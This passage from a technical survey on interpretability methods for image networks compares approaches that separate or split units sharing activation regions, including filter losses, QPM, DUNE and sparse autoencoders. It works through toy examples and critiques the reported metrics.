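The loss also makes units much more active, since raising the peak always improves the fit. In one VGG-16, a unit's highest activation on its own category averaged 949 with the loss and 41 without it. On other categories it averaged 82 with the loss and 13 without it, so the loss increased the ratio of own-category to other-category activation from about 3 to about 12.

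### Several units on one part

Nothing in the filter loss stops two units from responding to the same part. Each unit's loss depends only on its own feature maps, and the total is the sum of these losses, so a copy of a unit with a low loss gets the same low loss. Only the classification loss could discourage copies, if responding to another part would help the network classify better.

Zhang and colleagues labelled by hand the parts that units responded to in networks that each recognise one animal, and many units responded to the same part. In the horse network, 75.0% of the labelled units responded to the torso. In the cat network, 55.8% responded to the eyes and 32.7% to the nose and mouth. The bird network had the most even spread, with 36.5% on the torso and the rest divided among five other parts. The percentages fit a sample of 52 units per network, which would mean 39 torso units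 for the horse. Some overlap is unavoidable, because 512 activation peaks cannot each have their own cell on a grid of 196.

The method concentrates each unit's activation in one region but does not stop different units from sharing that region. It does change which features a unit can respond to, because a texture that covers a whole animal produces activity in many places and fits every template badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not suit textures. But a colour confined to one part fits a template as well as a shape does. On a bird with a red crown, a unit for red and a unit for the outline of the head could have the same single peak, the same mask and the same filter loss. An analyst would know more precisely where both units respond, but not which one responds to red.

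The method is also limited because its loss assumes one object per image and each unit serves one category. A layer that has to recognise many categories therefore has few units for each, unless it is very large.

### Groups that share a region on purpose

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare units with each other. They divide a layer's units into K groups and train the members of a group to have similar feature maps, while units in different groups should have different ones. The similarity of units i and j is

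s_ij = ρ_ij + 1,

where ρ_ij is the correlation between their maps across the training images. For each group, the loss adds up the similarities among its members and divides the sum by the similarities between its members and all units in the layer. The total loss is minus the sum of these ratios.

In an example with four units in two groups of two, the maps within each group are identical. If all four maps are the same, every similarity is 2, each ratio is 8/16 and the loss is −1. If the two groups are uncorrelated, the similarities between them drop to 1, each ratio is 8/12 and the loss is −1.33. If one group is active exactly where the other is not, giving a correlation of −1, each ratio is 1 and the loss reaches its minimum of −2. Minimizing this loss therefore favors groups that activate in different places, an incentive the filter loss lacks. Nobody has to choose the groups in advance,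 because training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the units with a standard clustering method.

Within a group, however, units are trained to cover the same object part or patch of background. Most of the single-category networks had five groups, which for 512 units means about 102 units per group. Shen and colleagues suggest that the small differences between these units' maps represent finer varieties of the part, but they did not test what those differences mean. If two units share a region, the method shows at most that they belong to the same group.

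For each unit, the researchers measured how its region divides among a few large areas, such as the background and a bird's head, torso, legs and tail. A unit is consistent if most of its region falls in one of these areas. Their main result is that, at equal coverage of the image, compositional networks were more consistent than both ordinary networks and those of Zhang and colleagues. Ordinary networks were barely more consistent than feature maps shuffled between images.

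This comparison also measures location, so a unit that responds to spotted feathers on both head and torso counts as inconsistent, although it responds to a single feature. The coverage score is also higher when units share activation regions, because a pixel counts as covered only if at least 20% of the layer's units are active there, or at least 103 units in a layer of 512.

### One winner per block

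*DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) separates units more directly by replacing the ReLU with a competition. It divides a layer into blocks of U units. In a convolutional layer, the units in a block compete at every grid position, and the winner passes on its response while the others output zero. Two units in the same block can therefore never be active at the same position in the same pass through the network.

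The winner is partly random. A unit with response h wins with probability exp(h) divided by the sum of exp(h) over its block. Suppose the two kernels from the first section, A for colour and edge together and B for the edge alone, form one block. On the original patch, A responds with 2 and B with 1, so A wins 73% of the time and B 27%. To classify an image, the network averages four random draws. There is a 71% chance that each unit wins at least one draw, so that both contribute at that position.

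Units in different blocks don't compete. With blocks of two, 256 units in a layer of 512 win at each position and can still share it. The rule separates 256 of the 130,816 pairs of units, or 0.2%. Blocks of eight leave 64 winners and separate 1.4% of the pairs. By comparison, Hu and colleagues measured 93% zeros in VGG-16's conv5_3, which leaves about 36 of 512 units active at a position without any competition. With Network Dissection's threshold of 0.5%, the average stays at 2.56 regions per position, as in any layer of 512 units.

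Preventing two units' activation regions from overlapping doesn't make the units respond to different features. If a block consisted of two copies of one unit, each would win the competition to activate half the time. Their activation maps would never overlap in any single pass, and an analyst could mistake them for detectors of different features.

Panousis and Chatzis tested whether competition makes units easier to name, mainly on transformers, a kind of network built around attention instead of convolutions. They assigned names using a model trained on images and captions, then checked the names of output units against the classes those units stand for. Averaged over four sets of images, 78.3% of the names were correct in a small transformer with blocks of sixteen competing units, almost the same as the 78.0% in the ordinary version. For convolutional units, the naming step averages each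 feature map over all positions, which discards the activation region. The tests therefore don't show whether competition helps with units that used to share a region.

### Separation in newer networks

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly aims to keep the few features used for each decision distinct from one another, rather than every unit in a layer. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) builds a classifier in three steps.

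1. Train an ordinary network with a feature diversity loss, which rises when strongly active and heavily weighted units respond in the same region.
2. Use an optimisation program to select 50 of the last layer's 2,048 units and assign five to each class. The score for a class is the sum of its five units' average activations.
3. Train the network further with this assignment fixed, so that the units adapt to their classes.

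The separation score for a class uses its five feature maps, each rescaled so that its values sum to 1. It is the sum of the highest of the five values at each position, divided by five. Five identical maps score 20%, and five maps without any overlap score 100%. On photographs of 200 bird species, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 57.7% and QPM scored 90.1%. On ImageNet the score rose from 37.1% to 64.1%, so a good deal of overlap remained. The score doesn't measure overlap between units that are never used for the same class.

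One of the paper's experiments shows that units can become less redundant in meaning without responding to more separate places in the image. The selection step can include a penalty for choosing units that are evidence for the same classes. Adding this penalty lowered the average similarity between each unit and its closest counterpart from 33.9 to 22.7, but the score for spatial separation barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.5%.

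QPM can sometimes give evidence about which feature a unit responds to, as well as where that feature is. It distinguishes the shiny cowbird from the bronzed cowbird by one unit, which is active at the eye. According to the dataset's annotations, the two species differ only in the bronzed cowbird's red eye, so the unit probably responds to the colour and not just to eyes. This inference depends on two classes differing in a single known property. Norrenbrock and colleagues think polysemantic units are still likely in such networks, and they did not measure whether the units match human concepts.

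*CHiQPM* (2025) starts from the same diversity loss, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) applies it when adapting visual foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. *Diverse by Design* (2026) relies on the architecture. It passes convolutional features through several attention heads, which are parallel modules that each combine information from across the image. Every class has one prototype (a learned example pattern) per head, so ten heads and 200 classes require 2,000 prototypes. The model compares each head's output only with that head's prototypes. But it picks the best position for each head separately, so two heads can still find their best match in the same place.

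### What retraining costs

The loss of accuracy is usually small.

| Method | Network and task | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | VGG-16, one animal against other images | 98.7% | 95.4% |
| Interpretable CNN | VGG-16, six animals | 89.7% | 91.6% |
| Compositional CNN | VGG-16, one animal against other images | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| Compositional CNN | VGG-16, six animals | 89.7% | 87.5% |
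| Competition, blocks of two | ResNet-18, 365 kinds of scene | 52.3% | 53.9% |
| Competition, blocks of eight | ResNet-18, 365 kinds of scene | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| QPM | ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| QPM | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.2% |

In the first row, the error rate more than triples, from 1.3% to 4.6%. The gain in the second row is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clearer units early in training make later learning easier, but their modified network also has an extra layer, and the accuracy table doesn't include an ordinary network with that layer for comparison.

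The more serious drawback is that all these methods produce a different network. Zhang and colleagues loaded pretrained weights only into the existing convolutional layers, initialized the fully connected layers from scratch and then trained all the layers, so a unit in the new network may not respond to the same thing as the corresponding unit in the original. Suppose a hospital wants to know why the classifier it already uses flagged a certain scan. A retrained classifier with more interpretable units could replace the old one, but it would not explain the old one's decision. To explain that decision, the hospital needs a method that leaves the weights unchanged, such as sorting a unit's activations by the inputs that drive them.

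## Splitting a unit by the inputs that drive it

Unit 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 responds strongly to digital clocks and to cauliflowers. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues split this unit in two without changing the network's output in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), by working out which units in the preceding layer made it respond to each kind of image. The same information exists for every unit in a shared region, although they did not use it to study shared regions.

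### Two causes for one response

Before the ReLU, each earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by the weight connecting it to the later unit. Hesse and colleagues calculate these contributions as activation times gradient, which gives the same numbers for a single layer. They sum the contributions over all positions in the image, then average them over the training images of one class. The result is an average relevance vector, with one number for each earlier unit.

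The first step is to find units that are relevant to at least two classes. A unit counts as relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class score in at least 75% of the training images. The 3% threshold is demanding, because an equal share among 2,048 units would be about 0.05%.

A unit that passes the test for two classes may still respond to only one feature, such as fur shared by two dog breeds. So Hesse and colleagues compare the unit's average relevance vectors for the two classes. If the cosine similarity is below 0.5, they classify the unit as polysemantic. For unit 1660, the similarity between "digital clock" and "cauliflower" is 0.47, just below the cut-off.

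They chose the cut-off by hand, with some support from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes with a similarity below 0.5 were also far apart in WordNet. But distance in WordNet is only a rough guide to visual difference, since a football and the moon can look alike.

To see what the vectors contain, suppose a unit has three inputs with weights of 2, 2 and 3. A clock activates the first input at 2, a cauliflower activates the second at 2, and both activate the third at 1.

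| | Earlier unit 1 | Earlier unit 2 | Earlier unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions for the clock | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Contributions for the cauliflower | 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The unit's activation is 7 in both cases, but the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.36. If the earlier layer had already merged the two objects into one unit, the vectors would be the same and the method would not separate them.

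### Dividing the weights

To split the unit, Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer in which three units replace the original one. They sort the earlier units into those that contribute mainly for clocks, mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. An automatic search sets how much larger one contribution must be than the other, choosing the value that makes the new clock and cauliflower units most active on their own classes relative to each other.

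The clock unit keeps all the original weights except those from the cauliflower inputs, and the cauliflower unit keeps all except those from the clock inputs. Both therefore include the shared inputs. The third unit, called the residual, has only the weights from the shared inputs, and the network subtracts its output so that these inputs count only once.

| | Weights | Activation on the clock | Activation on the cauliflower |
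|---|---|---|---|
| Clock unit | 2, 0, 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Cauliflower unit | 0, 2, 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Residual | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Clock + cauliflower − residual | 2, 2, 3 | 7 | 7 |

The weights in the last row equal the original weights, so the sum equals the original activation on every image, including images of neither class. The later layers therefore receive the same values, and the network's predictions don't change. This works only if the network adds the three units together before it applies the ReLU.

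Hesse and colleagues tested the split on validation images for all the units in the layer that met their definition. On images of its own class, the first new unit averaged 114% of the original activation, and the second averaged 125%. On images of the other class, the paper's text gives −9% for the first unit and −21% for the second, but its table swaps these two figures. The table's figures fit better because the residual averaged close to zero, so the two new units should add up to about 100% for each class. They add up to 105% and 104% with the table's figures, and to 93% and 116% with the text's. In either version, each new unit responds strongly to its own class and has a small negative value on the other.

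The new units are also easier to visualise. An optimised input for unit 1660 combined parts of clocks with cauliflower patterns. The inputs for the two new units mostly separated them, though faint cauliflower texture remained in the clock unit's input. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the leftover texture comes from connections the two units share.

The split shows that clocks and cauliflowers activate unit 1660 through largely different inputs, but it does not identify which property of a clock the unit responds to. That property could be the shape of the digits, their glow or the dark display behind them. Because the method compares whole classes, it also would not separate two features that both occur on clocks.

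### Clustering without class labels

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, does not use class labels. It takes the 100 images that activate a unit most and calculates a vector of contributions for each. It then uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the vectors into a chosen number of groups, and treats each group as a "virtual" unit. A new image belongs to the virtual unit whose average vector is closest to its own. The network does not change, so there are no new weights to optimise an input for.

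In ResNet-50, one unit split into images of lipstick and images of boars. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how similar the image patches within each group were. Their groups were more coherent than those made by clustering the whole layer's activations. They explain the difference using a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon. The layer's activations also reflect aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the picture, whereas the contributions to the unit include only what affected it. They did not test the groups with people. K-means also always returns the requested number of groups, even for a unit with a single feature.

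Analysts could first check which units are worth splitting. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose a score for this purpose. The score rises if the 50 image patches that activate a unit most form separate clusters, if the clusters match different classes, and if each cluster clearly fits one text description. In ResNet-50, units in the last stage scored higher than those in the previous stage.

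However, one of the score's three parts is flawed, though the other two are not affected. To estimate how well separated the clusters would be by chance, Gupta and Kumar rotate the points that represent the patches. Rotation preserves the distances between points, so the rotated points form the same clusters and give no baseline for chance. The score also describes the patches, not the unit's inputs, so a high value does not show that different earlier units are responsible for different clusters.

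### DUNE, step by step

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into any number of subunits by clustering individual activations and dividing the weights exactly. It needs no class labels or training.

1. Collect many strong activations of the unit. For each one, record a contribution vector, which lists how much each unit of the preceding layer added. The main experiments used up to 400,000 activations.
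2. Scale the vectors to length 1 and group them with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups and determines their number itself. If it finds only one group, the unit stays as it is.
3. Create one subunit for each group and divide the weights among the subunits. If an earlier unit contributes much more in some groups than in the rest, only the subunits for those groups receive its weight, in equal parts. Otherwise, all subunits get an equal part.
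4. Add up the subunits' outputs to recover the original activation.

Suppose step 2 finds three groups, and one earlier unit typically contributes 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in them. A margin ρ between 0 and 1 determines what counts as "much more". The first two groups share the weight if ρ times the smaller of their values exceeds the remaining value. With ρ = 0.5, this holds because 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 is greater than 0.1, so a weight of 2 would become 1, 1 and 0. DUNE tries twenty values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes the subunits respond most selectively to their own groups.

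For the unit with weights 2, 2 and 3, the clock subunit gets 2, 0 and 1.5 and the cauliflower subunit gets 0, 2 and 1.5. On the clock, they output 5.5 and 1.5, which add up to 7. Since the subunits divide the shared weight instead of each keeping all of it, DUNE needs no residual. It also divides the unit's constant among the subunits, in proportion to the average share of the weights each receives.

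Any split of a unit's weights into parts that add up to the original preserves its activation, even a random split, so exact recovery doesn't show that a split is meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore tested random splits of units in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. They measured how well one named concept predicts a unit's activation. The original units scored 10.5, random subunits only 13.4, and DUNE's subunits 34.1, so DUNE's gain doesn't come merely from having more units.

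### Results against sparse autoencoders

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE mainly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate a layer's activations as sums of learned features. In the main comparison, the autoencoders had eight times as many features as the layer had units, and the researchers adjusted DUNE to produce a similar number of subunits.

They used three measures of interpretability:

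- Three models that process images and text each saw the nine most activating images for two units from different methods, and chose the more coherent set. The majority decided the winner.
- The C-Score measures how similar a unit's 100 most activating images are, according to the network's own representation at the positions where the unit responded most.
- SIM@1 selects one named concept for each unit, predicts the unit's activation on new images from that concept, and measures the correlation with the actual activation.

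They measured faithfulness by ImageNet accuracy and by R², which is 100% if a method reproduces the layer's activations exactly.

The two main test networks were transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Each unit has an activation for each patch, much as a convolutional unit has one for each grid position. On ViT-B/16, a supervised transformer, DUNE won 79.1% of the judges' comparisons, compared with 62.8% for the best autoencoder. On DINOv2, DUNE won 66.9% and the best autoencoder won 57.0%, but Semi-NMF, an older matrix-factorisation method, won 78.1%.

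ConvNeXtV2 was the only convolutional network tested, and the results were weaker on it. The table compares it with ViT-B/16. For each network, the autoencoder row shows the variant with the highest C-Score, which also had the highest SIM@1 of the autoencoders.

| Network | Units | C-Score | SIM@1 | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Original | 36.4 | 11.3 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Best sparse autoencoder | 59.2 | 45.1 | 84.9% | 79.8% |
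| ViT-B/16 | DUNE | 71.1 | 42.9 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7% | 100% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | Best sparse autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7% | 84.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.7% | 100% |

On ConvNeXtV2, DUNE's subunits had the most similar top images, but a single concept predicted their activations barely better than it predicted the original units' activations. The judges ranked DUNE fourth of the six options, behind three autoencoders. Exact reconstruction also made little difference to classification on this network, because the autoencoders lost less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. On DINOv2, the four strongest autoencoders lost between 1.4 and 3.0 points. The evidence for DUNE is therefore strongest for transformers.

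The C-Score alone would be a poor basis for choosing a method. When Bağcı and colleagues built features for DINOv2 by clustering the layer's raw activations, the C-Score was 80.1, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. They had expected this, because the score measures similarity in the same representation used for clustering. But those features scored lower than DUNE on SIM@1 (25.7 against 34.1), and the judges also preferred DUNE.

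Another experiment tested the subunits' effects on a model that describes images. For each of 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it, Bağcı and colleagues found the units that supported answering "yes" to whether the object was there. With DUNE, switching all these subunits off removed the object from 69.1% of the descriptions and left 56.3% of the other objects in. Switching off the original units removed it from 18.9%, and switching off autoencoder features from 10% to 12%, though both left more than three quarters of the other objects in. The autoencoders did better when the researchers set the selected features to negative values instead of zero. The best of these settings, minus half the features' maximum, removed 52.9% of the target objects and left 60.4% of the others in. These results suggest that DUNE's subunits have fairly specific effects, but the experiment tested only whole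 objects such as dogs and laptops, not colours or textures.

DUNE is practical to run once the split exists, because it needs little extra memory. Producing the split for one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on one GPU, which Bağcı and colleagues attribute to unoptimised code and cautious settings. When they applied DUNE to two small language models, it again preserved the activations exactly, but how interpretable it was compared with autoencoders depended on the layer and the measure.

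The published method covers only linear layers and 1×1 convolutions, so it does not apply to VGG-16's 3×3 convolutions. In principle, an analyst could treat each of the nine positions in a 3×3 kernel as a separate set of inputs.

DUNE also splits each unit independently, so subunits of different units may respond to the same concept. Bağcı and colleagues suggest removing these duplicates afterwards by finding subunits with correlated outputs. But two units can also have correlated outputs when they respond to different features in the same places.

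### From one unit to several units in one region

Hesse et al., Dreyer et al., and Bağcı et al. all built their methods for one unit with several features, and none compares different units that are active at the same position. Their arithmetic suggests a way to make that comparison, but what follows is an untested inference from their work.

At one position, all units in a convolutional layer receive the same list of inputs, q. Unit i has the weights w_i1, w_i2 and so on, so its contribution vector there is

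c_i = (w_i1 · q_1, w_i2 · q_2, …, w_in · q_n).

Since q is the same for every unit, any difference between two contribution vectors at that position must come from the weights. In the original use, by contrast, the weights stay the same and the inputs vary between images.

In the example with colour and edge, both inputs are 1, so each unit's contribution vector equals its weights, (1, 1) for unit A and (0, 1) for unit B. Their cosine similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A and B share their whole region, but colour accounts for half of A's activation and none of B's. Unit C, with weights (1, 0), is as active as B, but the cosine similarity between their contribution vectors is 0.

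Cosine similarity also does not depend on how strongly a unit responds. A unit with weights (2, 2) would be twice as active as A, but its similarity to A would be 1, which is appropriate because both respond to colour and edge in the same proportions.

But the exact similarity depends on the image. If colour is ten times as strong as the edge, A's vector becomes (10, 1) and B's stays at (0, 1).

| Pair | Colour 1, edge 1 | Colour 10, edge 1 | Colour 1, edge 10 |
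|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| A and C | 0.71 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and a copy of A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B look almost unrelated on one patch and almost identical on another, although their weights never change. No single cut-off would therefore work. The value of 0.5 that Hesse and colleagues used does not apply here, because they chose it for comparing one unit's responses to two classes. Comparing the vectors on many patches would work better, because only the copy has a similarity of 1 on all of them.

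Even a similarity of 1 can mislead on a single patch. The first section used one kernel that counts white pixels and another with weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. At the right-hand border of the white block, the left column of the patch is white (1) and the right column is black (0), so both kernels have the same contribution vector, with a 1 for each white pixel and a 0 for each black one.

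This happens because an input of zero contributes nothing, whatever its weight. The second kernel is active only because the right column is dark, but the vector doesn't show that. The kernels differ on an entirely white patch, where the first kernel's four contributions are all 1 and add up to 4, while the second kernel has two contributions of 1 and two of −1, which add up to 0. Contribution vectors show which inputs produced an activation on a particular patch, but not everything the unit responds to or requires.

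A fuller test could adapt the clustering step of DUNE. An analyst would collect contribution vectors for two units at many positions in their shared region, scale them to length 1 and cluster them together. If every cluster contained vectors from both units, the units would probably depend on the same inputs. If the vectors formed a separate cluster for each unit, the units would depend on different inputs, even if their activations always rose and fell together. The same test could also improve the search for duplicate subunits, since subunits like B and C can have perfectly correlated outputs when colour and edge always occur together.

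In a real layer, two units that both receive one very strong input could have similar vectors for that reason alone, so the analyst would need to know how similar the vectors of other units at the same positions are. For kernels larger than 1 by 1, the vector should also have a separate entry for each position in the kernel, because adding up the positions would hide the difference between a unit that responds to a white left side and one that responds to a white right side.

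The larger problem is that the vectors cover only contributions from the preceding layer. In the toy example, the inputs have names, and "colour" explains A's response. In a deep network, unit 212 of the preceding layer might supply 40% of an activation and unit 87 another 25%. The analyst would then have to find out what those units respond to, and they too may be polysemantic or share activation regions with other units.

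This also affects the simpler question of whether two units respond to the same feature. Suppose the preceding layer has two copies of an edge unit, and two later units each take input from a different copy. Their contribution vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0, although both respond to the same edge. If both took input from one polysemantic unit, the similarity would be 1 on every patch, but an analyst still could not tell which of that unit's features had activated them. Dreyer and colleagues propose, as future work, clustering contributions from several layers back, which might reveal such duplicates. But this would require tracing each activation through more of the ReLUs and pooling layers that made the traced pictures hard to interpret.

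## Replacing units with features learned by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works within a single layer, unlike contribution vectors, which explain a unit in terms of earlier units. It rewrites the activations of all the layer's units at one position as a sum of a few features from a set usually larger than the number of units. Each feature is a weighted combination of units, like the concept vectors of Net2Vec, but training requires no labels. Training also does not change the original network.

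### From a layer's units to learned features

Write x for the list of all the units' activations at one grid position. In the standard form, which Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe, an encoder computes the features' activations h and a decoder rebuilds x from them:

h = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · h + b_dec

The W terms are matrices of learned weights and the b terms are learned constants. Each feature has one column in W_dec, called its direction, which is the pattern it adds to the units' activations. Training minimises

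‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in the features, and λ sets the balance between them. A variant called TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest encoder outputs at each position and sets the rest to zero.

An autoencoder can separate the two causes of unit A's activation in the example from the first section. Unit A responds to both colour and edge, and unit B responds only to the edge. A colour of strength 1 therefore adds (1, 0) to their activations, and an edge of strength 1 adds (1, 1). On the patch with both, x is (2, 1). An autoencoder with these two patterns as its directions can compute the colour as A − B and the edge as B. Both features then have an activation of 1, and the decoder rebuilds x exactly. Each feature has a single cause, but both are active on the same patch, so they still share a region as the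 units did.

The autoencoder can separate colour from edge only if they sometimes occur separately in its training images. If they always occur together with equal strength, x is always a multiple of (2, 1), and one merged feature in that direction is enough. The merged feature also has a lower penalty on total activation. With directions of length 1, it needs an activation of √5 (2.24), while the separate features need a total of 1 + √2 (2.41). A TopK autoencoder would use one of its k places instead of two. Like Network Dissection, a sparse autoencoder therefore cannot separate two properties that always occur together in its images.

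### Curve detectors between the known units

The curve units of InceptionV1 are a good test case because researchers already know a lot about them. For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of this network. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring large activations because most positions lie on backgrounds and produce small ones. The training used 5 billion activation vectors. The autoencoders had twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in the two deepest, mixed3a and mixed3b. These two layers run kernels of different sizes in parallel branches, and Gorton trained each of their autoencoders on only one branch. For mixed3b, she used the 5×5 branch, which contains most of the curve units.

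Some of the learned features matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered. Gorton tested the features on artificial images of curves with a range of orientations and radii, as researchers had done with the units. This is stronger evidence than photographs, because only the curve changes between images. She also looked at optimised inputs and at photographs from ten levels of activation. However, if the new features are as broadly tuned as the units, a curve will activate more features with neighbouring orientations than before, and shared regions on curves will become more common.

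One double-curve unit, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split mainly into three features. Two of them responded to one curve each, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. The penalty should have this effect, since it is higher when two features describe one curve than when a single feature does.

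Another unit in mixed3b responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for furry boundaries with the same orientation. Both features should be active in the same place on the outline of a cat. An analyst could tell them apart with the outline of a table, which should activate only the general detector.

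Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers these findings as examples. The paper gives no reconstruction error, average number of active features or repeated runs. Later experiments showed that features often spread across branches. When she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch. Autoencoders limited to one branch will therefore miss some features.

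Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, with k = 32 and sixteen times as many features as units. In mixed4d, units from the 1×1 branch supplied a large part of many colour features, while units from the 5×5 branch supplied roughly half of most features for animal parts. This makes sense because a 1×1 kernel covers only one position of its input, so it cannot compare neighbouring positions. A feature's weights can therefore hint at whether it responds to colour or shape. However, the study's evidence consists of examples, and Bozoukov trained only on the ten most active positions in each image, so the features may describe backgrounds poorly.

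### Sharing by construction

In a TopK autoencoder, the setting k limits how many features can share a position. With k = 32, up to 32 features are active at each position, hardly fewer than the 36 or so of 512 units active at a position in VGG-16's conv5_3, according to the figures of Hu and colleagues. Other studies use very different numbers. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared methods on the transformer DINOv2 using 2,000 features, of which 90% were inactive, leaving about 200 active per patch.

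*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measured which features are active together. It applies an autoencoder with 8,192 features to a transformer version of CLIP, which divides each image into 14 by 14 patches. On average, 12 features are active per patch, which makes 66 pairs. The training also nests the features, so that roughly the first 66 must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 311, and so on up to the full set. Early features therefore learn coarse content, and later ones add detail. Because a detailed feature is usually active with a coarser one, this design makes shared activation regions more likely.

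To find such pairs, Wittenmayer and colleagues calculate how much of feature j's activity falls on patches where feature i is also active:

C_ij = (sum of j's activations on patches where both are active) / (sum of j's activations on all patches).

Suppose "rim" has activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on four patches, and "alloy wheels" is active on the first three. Then C is (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. C could be much lower in the other direction, because "alloy wheels" may be active on many patches without a visible rim. If C_ij is at least 0.75, CFM records i as a parent of j. This threshold is far above chance, since an average feature is active on only 0.15% of patches.

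The resulting pairs include wholes and parts, general and specific objects, and objects and their materials. Human raters judged most of the pairs they saw to be mostly or fully related. GPT-5.5 assessed 1,000 pairs using the images that most strongly activated their features. It identified a recognisable concept in both features of 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of these. In the other 351, the two recognisable features were regularly active on the same patches but had no obvious hierarchy. Properties such as the colour and texture of one surface could produce such pairs, but Wittenmayer and colleagues did not check for this.

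Features that are active together can also partly cancel each other. Fel and colleagues measured how often features with conflicting directions are active at once. On DINOv2, an ordinary TopK autoencoder scored 135.7 on this measure and their own variant scored 0.012, where lower is better. When features cancel, accurate names for them may still be little help in describing the units' activations at that position.

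### Locating the features

An autoencoder's features have the same spatial resolution as units, because each feature has one activation per position. If researchers average over positions first, they lose the location entirely. *SALVE* (2025), for example, trains an autoencoder on the 512 averaged outputs of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, so its features describe whole images.

Transformers' attention layers also mix information between patches, so a patch's activations may reflect something elsewhere in the image. Wittenmayer and colleagues say that ordinary patch activations are poorly localised, and for that reason they did not trust a test of the original units that hides everything outside a unit's active area. CFM therefore averages the activations of patches that are similar according to another vision model, then passes the averages to the autoencoder.

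They tested the effect of this averaging step on images with labelled parts. Locality is the average IoU of the best-matching feature for each part in each image. Consistency is stricter and requires one feature to match the part in all the images where both the feature and the part occur. Without the averaging step, consistency fell from 15.4% to 11.8%, and average performance in separate segmentation tests fell from 41.4% to 28.3%, but locality only fell from 43.4% to 43.2%. So without the step, some feature usually still covered each part about equally well, but it was less often the same feature across images.

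The number of active features also affects these scores. The table shows versions of CFM trained on ImageNet. The pairs column assumes that every patch has exactly k active features.

| k | Pairs sharing a patch | Variance not reconstructed | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 18.7% | 39.9% | 16.0% |
| 12 | 66 | 14.8% | 43.4% | 15.4% |
| 32 | 496 | 10.8% | 47.5% | 14.0% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 7.8% | 48.9% | 13.0% |
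| 128 | 8,128 | 4.3% | 50.2% | 13.1% |

A lower k reduces sharing but loses more information. Locality rises at higher k partly because more features are active, which leaves more candidates to choose from when scoring each part.

### Naming features that share a region

Since sharing remains, the benefit must come from features that are easier to name. The evidence is good, though some scores exaggerate it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) measure the similarity of the images that activate a unit or feature, giving more weight to images with stronger activations. Across five layers of CLIP, the best original unit in each layer scored 0.01. With as many features as units, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of autoencoder. With 64 times as many, the best feature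 from a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps an average of k features per image, scored 1.00 in every layer.

These are the scores of the single best unit or feature, and a larger set is more likely to contain a very good one. The score also rescales activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The original units can have negative activations, so an ordinary image gets a value somewhere in the middle and still counts toward the score. A sparse feature is zero on most images, so those images don't count. An original unit can therefore score close to zero even if the images that activate it most strongly are all alike.

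When participants chose the more coherent of two sets of images, their choice agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when the scores were furthest apart. But Pach and colleagues used CLIP's summary of the whole image, so the results do not concern regions. The DUNE comparison on ConvNeXtV2 is more relevant to convolutional networks. In that comparison, a single concept predicted the best autoencoder's features much better than it predicted the original units.

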